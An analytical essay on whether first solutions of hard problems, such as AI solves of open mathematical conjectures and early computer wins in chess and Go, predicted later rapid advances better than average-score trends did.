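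The effect should be larger for stronger models, which can solve more of the repaired problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June, a month after the AI co-mathematician scored 48% on the original. Only about 62% of the original problems were sound. A system that solved 88% of those and got no credit for the rest would have scored about 55% on the original, so most of the 40-point difference could have come from the corrections.

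OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 both scored 88%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. According to LLM Reference, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 in a run that began on 29 September 2026. If Naskręcki's problem survived the audit, GPT-6.1 Sol solved it in an ordinary single run, six months after it had been solved in only one of eleven attempts.

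GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that this time the solution was close to his own and didn't rely on a numerical shortcut. QbitAI reported on 12 September that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. When Tier 4 launched fourteen months earlier, Epoch AI had written that some of its problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

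This first solve came too late to warn of a jump on Tier 4, because Claude Fable 5 had already scored 88%, leaving at most 12 points to gain. The share of problems solved at least once by any model was more informative. Models had together solved 40 of the 41 problems, while Fable 5 solved 36 in a single run, so the remaining room for improvement was mostly in reliability. GPT-6 Astra made nearly all of that improvement when it was released. Saturation on Tier 4 did not carry over to open problems, as the same model scored only 3% on Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős conjectures under the standard rules.

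### How the trend forecast turned out

Epoch AI extrapolated from average scores to forecast a score of 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026. The best score it reported in March on the original problems was 50%, from GPT-5.4 Pro. On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on 12 June. The forecast, made before the corrections, was therefore too high for the original problems, at least as of March, and too low for the corrected ones.

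Neither comparison is quite fair, because 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were faulty and a score of 70% may have been impossible on the original version. If faulty problems never earned credit, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% means it solved about 87% of the sound ones, and progress had already exceeded the forecast by March. If models often got credit for faulty problems, that share was lower.

The ever-solved share isn't clearly a better predictor than the trend line. Epoch AI used it to check that the projected 70% was plausible, not to make a separate forecast, so the two methods' errors can't be compared. It was also based on the same faulty problems. A trend line can partly account for a constant rate of faulty problems because they affected past scores too, at least until scores approach the limit. But an estimate of which problems are out of reach is reliable only if few problems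 are faulty.

### A comparison from cybersecurity

SRE-Bench tests whether models can reverse engineer software, meaning work out what a program does from its compiled form without the source code. OpenAI reports the average score and the share of tasks solved within four attempts for two successive models:

| Model | Solved in a single attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
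| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@4 correctly indicated that GPT-6 Astra's average score would be higher, but it greatly underestimated the increase. Even if GPT-6 Astra always solved every task that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved within four attempts, those tasks would account for only 68.7 points of its score, so at least 19 of the 32 points it gained must have come from tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on all four attempts.

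With more attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of those tasks before the next model did. On FrontierMath, the share of problems GPT-5 solved at least once rose by about seven points when it was given 32 attempts instead of four. A similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench would have raised its share to about 76%, still 12 points below the next model's average.

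## First solutions of open mathematical problems, and the failures behind them

Unlike the problems in FrontierMath's four tiers, open problems have no known answer, so a system that solves one gives mathematicians something new. The mathematician Daniel Litt separates AI results that are exciting in themselves from results that matter as a leading indicator. A proof of a famous theorem is valuable even if its method never works again, while a minor conjecture that several models can settle may be better evidence about AI progress in the coming months.

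In March 2026, an AI model solved a moderately interesting open problem. By November, a mathematician working with another model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. So first solutions came before a rapid advance, but it is less clear how much a forecaster could have learned from each one at the time.

### Two early mistakes

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers publicised what they believed were mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls that Kevin Weil, then a vice president of the company, posted that the model had found solutions to Erdős problems and later deleted the post. GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature, which is useful but is little evidence that it could prove anything new. This mistake is easy to make because a problem stays on a list of open problems until someone tells the list's keeper about a solution.

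The other mistake was about whether a proof was correct. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but not published. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first batch and published its attempts, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five were probably right, but one that it had been confident in was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Because OpenAI published all ten attempts, readers could at least see the failures as well as the successes.

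Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, would have caught the February error but not the October one, because a proof copied from an old paper also passes the check.

### March to August 2026

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a separate Epoch AI benchmark of 50 unsolved problems. Most require a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but that a program can check. The first one solved was a conjecture that Will Brian had published with Paul Larson in 2019 and had failed to prove several times since. In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then all solved it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own test setup.

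Three companies had trained those models, so the result didn't depend on one lucky training run, and the date of the first solve depended partly on when somebody gave a model the problem. The solve was a weaker guide to the rest of the list. Brian had rated his problem only "Moderately Interesting", and Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. If models kept failing on the others, a forecaster couldn't tell whether the models were too weak or the problems had no such solution.

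On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom had long criticised using the problems on his website to measure AI progress, partly because many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He makes an exception for this conjecture and two others, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, and calls their solution a watershed.

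OpenAI found the disproof while testing a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems". The disproof is weaker evidence of a jump in capability if that collection was large. But *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people had been trying AI on Erdős problems since early 2025, and that far more people were doing so by the end of that year. Nobody counted those attempts, but if earlier models had had much chance of settling famous conjectures, they would probably have settled one sooner. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded in May that something had changed, without knowing how often the new model would succeed.

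Two months later, on 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about polynomial maps for which a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. Such a map can be reversed near every point, and the conjecture is that another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only direct calculation.

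By July, models from two companies had helped to disprove famous conjectures. Because both results were disproofs, they left open the possibility that AI was good at finding counterexamples but still poor at proving general statements. On 1 August, less than two weeks after the second disproof, OpenAI published ten results by an internal model. They included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Proving such limits requires a general argument that covers every possible packing.

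OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all the solutions at roughly $2,000. At about $200 a result, a company could afford to try thousands of problems, and a forecaster could have predicted a much larger batch from that price alone. But the figure covers only the problems that the model solved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without getting a solution.

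A failure was also published in August. A member of staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Claude didn't prove it, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

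That was a fair reading of the mathematics, because even a proof that the share is 100% would allow rare exceptions. But it turned out to be a poor forecast, since the proof came three months later. When a model fails at a problem but makes a large advance on a neighbouring one, the result may deserve more weight than a plain failure. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, and nobody has counted the near misses that were not followed by a solution.

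### Objections to the announcements

Tao raises four objections to such announcements: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, human guidance and overlap with existing literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth.

Some researchers report their failures. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported all the results, according to Quanta Magazine. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

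Cost matters to a forecaster because it affects how many more results will follow. A result that costs $200 suggests that many more are coming soon, while one that costs millions of dollars does not, even if it looks just as impressive.

Human guidance is harder to measure than cost. The people who use these systems tend to know a lot of mathematics, and they may steer a model towards an answer without meaning to. If a result needed months of an expert's judgment, it is weak evidence about what the model would do alone.

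Solutions overlap with existing literature to varying degrees. In the October 2025 episode, the full answer was already in print. In other cases, a model combines known results in a way nobody had tried, as much human research does. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable with a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Such a solution would be real but would predict less about problems that need new ideas.

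They add that nobody runs different models on the same problems. As a result, we don't know when AI first became able to prove these theorems, or whether other current models could do it. This is a serious gap for a leading indicator, because the announcement date is only the latest date by which the ability existed.

None of these objections casts doubt on a proof that Lean has checked. They limit what a forecaster can infer from it.

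### A list fixed in advance

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to meet these objections. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark existed.

Each model works without human help or internet access and has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must submit a Lean proof or disproof of the conjecture. Because the problems are open, no model can copy a complete solution, though it can build on old techniques.

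In the standard run, with a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this didn't count because it cost $405. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, and the testers had mistakenly let it spend nearly twice the intended budget. Its score was 3%, and would have been 4% if the third conjecture had counted.

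The Lean requirement probably lowers the scores. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument and still score zero. The four models that scored zero couldn't deliver a checked proof within the budget, but they may still have had some idea how to solve the problem.

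### What the repeat attempts showed

The testers then ran GPT-6 Astra again on most of the list, often with larger budgets and different settings:

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74, on colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126, on primes that divide sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1, on sets with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
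| No. 548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571, on how many edges a graph can have | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures, as noted earlier, all failed.

All five would look much the same in an announcement, as a checked solution to a problem that mathematicians care about. Only repeated attempts show whether the model can solve a problem almost every time or might not solve it again. Even three or four repeats give only a rough estimate. One success in three attempts is compatible with a reliability anywhere from about 1% to 90%, and six successes in six attempts are still compatible with a true rate of little more than half.

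How difficult a solution looks to a human doesn't predict how often GPT-6 Astra finds it either. Bloom describes the proof of No. 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, as surprisingly short and elegant. The proof counts a certain set of orderings in two ways and compares the totals. Yet GPT-6 Astra found it in only one of three attempts, the same rate as for No. 571, whose solution Bloom considers the hardest of the five.

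No. 1, the oldest of the five, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős suspected in 1931 that the largest number in a set of n members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. Before that, the lowest fraction achieved by a known set was about 22%. By Litt's distinction, this may be the most exciting of the five results in itself, but it is a weaker sign of dependable ability than No. 74.

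A model that can reach a result in several ways is less likely to have found it by luck. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of No. 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of No. 126 do too. The three approaches to No. 126 give bounds of different strengths. The two disproofs of No. 1 seem to be essentially the same. A forecaster might expect a model that finds several arguments to do better on a variation of the problem, although nobody has tested that here.

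Repeated attempts also strengthen the comparison between models. A difference of two solves to none, in 68 attempts each, could easily be luck. But on Nos. 74 and 126, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs combined. Excluding the two attempts that drew attention to these conjectures still leaves eight successes and eight failures, a split that would be extremely unlikely if the models were equally able.

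The costs support the complaint about undisclosed failures. The cheapest successful attempts, one for each of the five conjectures, cost about $1,600 in total. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 140 times as much. A company could truthfully report only the first figure, but a reader who used it to predict the price of the next breakthrough would badly underestimate it.

Failing about three times on one conjecture doesn't rule out a fair chance of solving it. But together, the 172 failures suggest that the model's average chance on the 56 conjectures was below about 2% per attempt. So the five solves were good evidence that GPT-6 Astra could solve some of the list again, but not that it would soon solve the rest.

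### The autumn results

In September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon", at least for this test setup and budget, but that description soon stopped being accurate.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the problems had been solved, and set a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" to work on the remaining ones. The effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. A dispute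 over the proof's origins followed, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

No one could have predicted the new result from a score of 3% at $300 per problem, because the result came from a stronger model with a budget thousands of times larger. It is evidence of what the best system can do once at great expense, whereas the benchmark measures what a system does routinely at a modest price.

In October, OpenAI released the larger batch that August's prices had made likely. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI also said that almost all the manuscripts came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field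 Already In Shock* (2026), so human guidance during the search explains little of this batch. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that the release shocked even the firmest sceptics of AI in mathematics.

OpenAI said it had formalised 300 of the main results in Lean. Within two days, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), it had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three because of a sign error, so the count of first solves was still changing after the headlines appeared.

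A good part of October's shock could have come from the number of problems tried rather than a jump in capability. The 372 results from 4,000 problems are a rate of about 9%, though some are substantial progress rather than full solutions. GPT-6 Astra's 3% rate on Bloom's list would already have given about 120 solutions on 4,000 problems. Bloom had picked his 68 problems for difficulty, so the rate on a broader list might well have been higher.

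Bloom's list offers a better check, because he had fixed it before the release. People and AI systems had solved five of its 68 problems by the start of September and 17 by 29 October, according to the tally that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. OpenAI's release accounted for many of the 17. GPT-6 Astra had failed at least once on each of the twelve newly solved problems, and at least five of them were among the 56 that it had failed on repeatedly. If its chance per attempt was below 2%, a few more tries would have produced a handful of new solutions at best, so twelve new solutions point to a more capable model.

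The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's model didn't have to write its proofs in Lean on a $300 budget, and the tally includes solutions from anyone. The tally is also the share of problems ever solved, over an unknown number of attempts, so it can't be substituted for the score a newer model would get in one run under the benchmark's rules. Future scores will need adjusting too, because later models may have been trained on the published solutions.

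### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge, of Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic.

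The proof and October's results both involved AI but have little else in common. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search with an easier version of the mathematics, then directed it to a setting where combining two ideas looked possible. He credits Claude with a key idea for a late step. A forecaster can conclude that an expert and a model together can now settle the most famous problem in mathematics, but it is unknown how far the model would have got alone.

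In another respect, this solve is better evidence than the earlier ones. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that until November one could suspect that the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before any system could attempt it, so nobody chose it after seeing the result. A week before the result, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky also expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including AI research, but a proof in number theory does not establish that they will work in other fields.

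### How much warning did the first solves give?

The tests that report how many problems they attempted don't combine into a trend:

| Test | Attempted | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 problems | 23 small improvements (34%) |
| Formal proof search on Erdős problems, 2026 | 353 statements | 9 (3%) |
| First Proof, second batch, 2026 | 10 problems | 7 (70%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 conjectures | 2 (3%) |
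| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 problems | 372 groups of results (9%) |

The percentages differ mostly because the tasks differ. AlphaEvolve only had to beat an existing record. First Proof used problems that humans had already solved with short proofs, and counted a problem as solved if referees gave any of four systems a passing grade. The nine statements in the proof search that Adamczewski and Bloom describe include variants and parts of problems, and only four whole problems were unambiguously resolved. A forecaster who plotted the percentages by date would see them fall, rise, fall and rise again, even though the systems improved throughout.

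Average scores were rising over the same months, and the rise began before the first solves. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best run went from 13% to 31% between October 2025 and January 2026, before GPT-5.4 Pro solved Brian's problem. The Decoder reports that among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026 and Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version in June. Someone who followed only the averages would have had good reason to expect AI to start solving open problems, so at the beginning of this sequence the averages may have been a leading indicator of the first solves.

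First solves became more useful as indicators from May onwards, because scores on problems with known answers were approaching their ceiling and were a poor measure of research ability, while there was still plenty of room for progress on open problems. The unit distance result and August's batch of cheap solutions were both early signs of the large number of solutions in October. It is hard to show that they predicted this better than simply assuming progress would continue, because nobody had a record of average performance on open problems from which to extrapolate.

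Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that rise may reflect greater willingness to disclose AI use. The rise still suggests that the advance reached beyond a few laboratories' showcase results, though not into every part of mathematical research. Litt has written that finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it, and none of these tests measures that ability.

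The fact that first solutions came before rapid advances is weaker evidence that they predict such advances than it looks, because almost any event precedes an advance in a field improving this fast. The false claim of October 2025 also came shortly before one. A forecaster who believed it would have been wrong about GPT-5 but still right about the following year. Mathematics is also examined here because it advanced. A fair test would include fields that stalled after a striking first solution, which attract much less attention.

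## Chess and Go: first wins compared with rating trends

Chess programs have had ratings since 1967, so chess has a long record of average performance, which open mathematical problems lacked. Go's record is less complete. In both games, we can compare the first wins over strong humans with the rating trend at the time and ask which better predicted when a machine would beat the best player.

### What a rating predicts

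The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that most chess organisations use. A win is worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player's rating goes up after a better score than the formula predicts and down after a worse one. A program 400 points weaker than its opponent expects 1/11, or about 0.09 points a game. If every point came from a win, its chance of winning at least one game in ten would be 1 − (10/11)^10, or about 61%:

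| Points below the opponent | Expected score per game | Chance of at least one win in ten games, if there are no draws |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 600 | 0.03 | 27% |
| 400 | 0.09 | 61% |
| 200 | 0.24 | 94% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 99.9% |

A program that gained 50 points a year would therefore probably get its first win at least eight years before it matched its opponent's rating, even though its own rating rose in a straight line.

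Draws make early wins rarer than this. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg) fitted a formula for draws to about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000. When a player rated 2400 has the white pieces against one rated 2800, the formula gives a 14% chance of a draw. Draws then account for most of the 0.09 points, and the chance of at least one win in ten games falls to about 20%. However, weaker players do somewhat better than Elo's formula predicts. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) found that favourites with a 400-point advantage scored 88.2% in real games, compared with the 91% predicted by Elo's formula.

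Ratings are a better measure of progress than raw scores because they take the opponents' strength into account. At the annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where humans played computers, the computers took 46% of the points in 1986 and 42% in 1992. Their share fell because the early events had mostly featured local players, while the later ones included masters and grandmasters.

### Chess from 1967 to 1997

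In January 1967, Mac Hack VI, a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, scored half a point in five games at its first tournament and received a provisional rating of 1239. A report from the time, reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2017), called it a beginner and its play "extremely erratic". Later that year it beat a player rated 1510, the first time a computer had won a tournament game against a human.

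A program rated 1239 would score about 0.17 points a game on average against such a player. Mac Hack played 18 tournament games in 1967, so at least one win of this kind was likely without any sudden improvement.

In 1968, the International Master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In spring 1978, the year the bet came due, the leading program was rated 2040 on the US scale, on which Levy's rating would have been about 2420. Based on these ratings, the program's expected score over five games was half a point. It scored one and a half, and Levy won the match. The program's unexpectedly good score would have been a poor basis for predicting that Levy would soon lose. He beat the reigning computer champion 4–0 in 1984 and didn't lose a match to a program until December 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

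Deep Thought had already beaten Bent Larsen in November 1988, the first time a computer beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Whether this was the first win over a grandmaster depends on whether matches count, because another program, HiTech, had beaten the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a match two months earlier.

Larsen's defeat was roughly in line with the rating trend. The best program's rating had risen from 1529 at the end of 1968 to 2258 in 1981, or about 58 points a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 2680 by late 1988. Deep Thought's results in the tournament where it beat Larsen corresponded to a rating of 2745, though eight games give only a rough estimate.

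The same line reaches the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in about 1992, five years too early. Kasparov beat Deep Thought in both games of a short match in 1989, and the former champion Anatoly Karpov beat it the following year. Mikhail Botvinnik, another former world champion, also overestimated computers. He predicted a 6–6 tie before twelve programs played twelve Dutch masters in April 1989, but the humans won 8½–3½. Deep Thought was unavailable for that match.

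Average scores against grandmasters gave a later date. At the Harvard Cup, a series of six events between grandmasters and programs, the programs' share of the points rose unevenly from 16% in 1989 to 35% in 1995. A straight line fitted to all six results reaches 50% in about 1999, which would mean parity with grandmasters in general rather than with the champion. IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, did not take part.

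Kasparov first lost games to computers shortly before he lost a match to one. In 1994, the program Chess Genius knocked him out of a rapid chess tournament. In February 1996, he lost the first game of a six-game match to Deep Blue, becoming the first reigning champion to lose to a computer at normal tournament speed. He won the match 4–2.

Deep Blue's one win, two draws and three losses correspond to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's. If those results reflected its true chances in each game, an unimproved Deep Blue would have had about a 9% chance of winning a six-game rematch. IBM upgraded the machine, and it won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

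| What a forecaster could have used | What it implied |
|---|---|
| Program ratings, 1968 to 1981 | Parity with the champion in about 1992 |
| Harvard Cup scores, 1989 to 1995 | Parity with grandmasters in about 1999 |
| Deep Thought's win over Larsen, 1988 | No date without an assumed rate of progress |
| Deep Blue's match score in 1996, plus 58 points a year | Parity with the champion in early 1998 |

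The last forecast is the closest, but it depends little on the first win. It uses Deep Blue's total of two points from six games, and four draws and two losses would have given the same deficit. It also requires a rate of improvement, which has to come from the rating trend. The win did show that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at least once under match conditions, which draws would not have shown.

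### Chess after Deep Blue

Deep Blue's victory didn't bring a sudden improvement in ordinary chess programs. *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs against each other on standard hardware. The paper measured each jump in ratings by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. A wider survey of 37 technological trends (Grace 2020) reported ten jumps of a century or more, none of them in chess.

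The one notable exception was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. AI Impacts attributes part of it to faster computers, which the testers introduced at about the same time as a much stronger version of the program Rybka. A forecaster who didn't know about the new hardware would have overestimated the improvement in the software.

The Swedish list doesn't include Deep Blue, which ran on 480 custom chips, so it can't show whether that machine was ahead of the trend. Publicly available programs on the list improved at much the same pace before and after 1997.

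Those programs took several more years to overtake the best humans. Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and Deep Junior drew 3–3 with Kasparov in early 2003. Later that year, six years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, Sonas published a series of articles arguing, with support from recent results, that the contest was about even, that human players were improving too, and that computers would not inevitably surpass them.

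The sceptical forecast soon proved wrong. Computers won team matches against strong grandmasters by 8½–3½ in 2004 and 8–4 in 2005. Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in November 2005 is the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

By 2006, beating top players no longer required special hardware. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 that year on a commercially available computer, examining about 8 million positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. In 2009, a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. The 1997 match therefore came eight or nine years before computers were dependably better than the best human players, and better software accounted for much of the improvement in between.

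### Go before AlphaGo

Go programs rarely entered human tournaments in the early years, so estimates of their strength are partly guesswork. Handicaps are a useful substitute for ratings. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even contest measures the gap between the players. A program's first win at each smaller handicap is a first solution of a harder task.

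From 2006, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that do best. In August 2008, one of these programs, MoGo, beat a professional when given a nine-stone handicap. Zen beat a former top player with four stones in March 2012, and Crazy Stone beat another with four stones a year later. A straight line fitted to these three results reaches an even game in early 2016, when AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

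The fit is partly luck. Without the 2013 result, the line reaches an even game in early 2015, and the three wins were selected in hindsight from a longer record. But the handicap wins show a rate of progress, which Deep Thought's win over Larsen did not. A series of first solves on steadily harder versions of one task can be extrapolated in much the same way as a rating.

Forecasts made before AlphaGo varied widely. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was about a year too early. The trend then slowed, so in 2014 the same method would probably have given a later date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought it would take another decade. Michael Bowling, who had worked on poker programs, said in early 2015 that it would take at most five years. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, written just before the match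 with Lee, reports that people in AI had not expected AlphaGo's progress for another ten years or so.

### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the program had also beaten the other leading programs, even after giving them four free moves at the start of each game. Google says it invited Fan Hui once AlphaGo seemed ready for a greater challenge, so internal results against other programs came before the first win over a professional and helped determine its date.

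Outsiders had much less warning. The match was played in private, and Google announced the result in late January 2016, six weeks before AlphaGo played Lee. The announcement included ratings based on thousands of games, so the first win and the new rating became public at the same time.

Five straight wins are consistent with a wide range of strengths. A program exactly as strong as Fan Hui would win all five games about 3% of the time, one 100 rating points stronger about 11% of the time, and one 400 points stronger 62% of the time. The score was therefore good evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan Hui, but not good evidence of how much stronger. Fan Hui also won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

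At the time, many people thought AlphaGo would struggle against Lee. The chess writer Dana Mackenzie noted that one list ranked Fan Hui about 370th in the world and Lee 4th, and compared AlphaGo's win over Fan to Deep Thought's defeat of Levy in 1989. If Go had followed chess's timetable, a machine would have beaten a top player seven and a half years later. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) that it was unclear how AlphaGo would do against the best players. Lee at first expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst.

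AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It used about as much computing power as it had against Fan Hui, so extra hardware during play doesn't explain the result. Lee won the fourth game, the only official game AlphaGo lost to a human.

AlphaGo was still improving quickly. The University of Alberta's *UAlberta-spawned AlphaGo program takes on world's top player* reports that it had improved continually for more than two years, mostly by playing against itself, by the time it met the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. AlphaGo won that match too. Five months later, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play instead of human games. It also combined two neural networks into one, which made training simpler, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten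 Ke Jie, a difference of about 360 rating points.

Leela Zero, a strong, free, open-source program developed outside Google, appeared about 18 months after AlphaGo. Henrik Karlsson notes that human professionals began to improve noticeably around the time of its release, rather than when AlphaGo first won.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, in a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo added very little new technology to earlier AI "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". On this account, methods can accumulate steadily and still produce a sudden rise in results, and a graph of earlier programs' strength would not have predicted AlphaGo's. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* supports his point about technology, finding no genuinely new insight in AlphaGo's algorithms, which combined known methods with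 excellent engineering.

The main counterargument is that Google spent far more on the problem than anyone had before. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. In DeepMind's tests, the program's rating ranged from about 2200 to well over 3000 depending on the hardware, roughly the gap between a good amateur and a professional. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while one or two built Facebook's competing program. Comparing AlphaGo with earlier programs therefore mixes the effects of better methods and more money, and nobody ran the older programs on equally powerful hardware to separate them.

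Other programs were also improving fast. Facebook's program gained two or three amateur ranks within a few months of late 2015, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached a high amateur rank in January 2016. Both used neural networks, as AlphaGo did. So some of the gap between AlphaGo and the trend would have closed within months even without Google.

Hardware can't explain all of it, though. The version that gave other programs four free moves ran on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and eight graphics processors. That was powerful for computer Go, but much less powerful than the full cluster.

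If we want to forecast the strength of the best program, a rise well above the trend is a capability jump even if extra spending caused it. But to forecast how quickly methods improve, we should subtract the effect of the extra hardware and staff. Spending may also have been a leading indicator, since a forecaster who knew that a large company had joined the field had a reason to expect faster progress before AlphaGo's first win.

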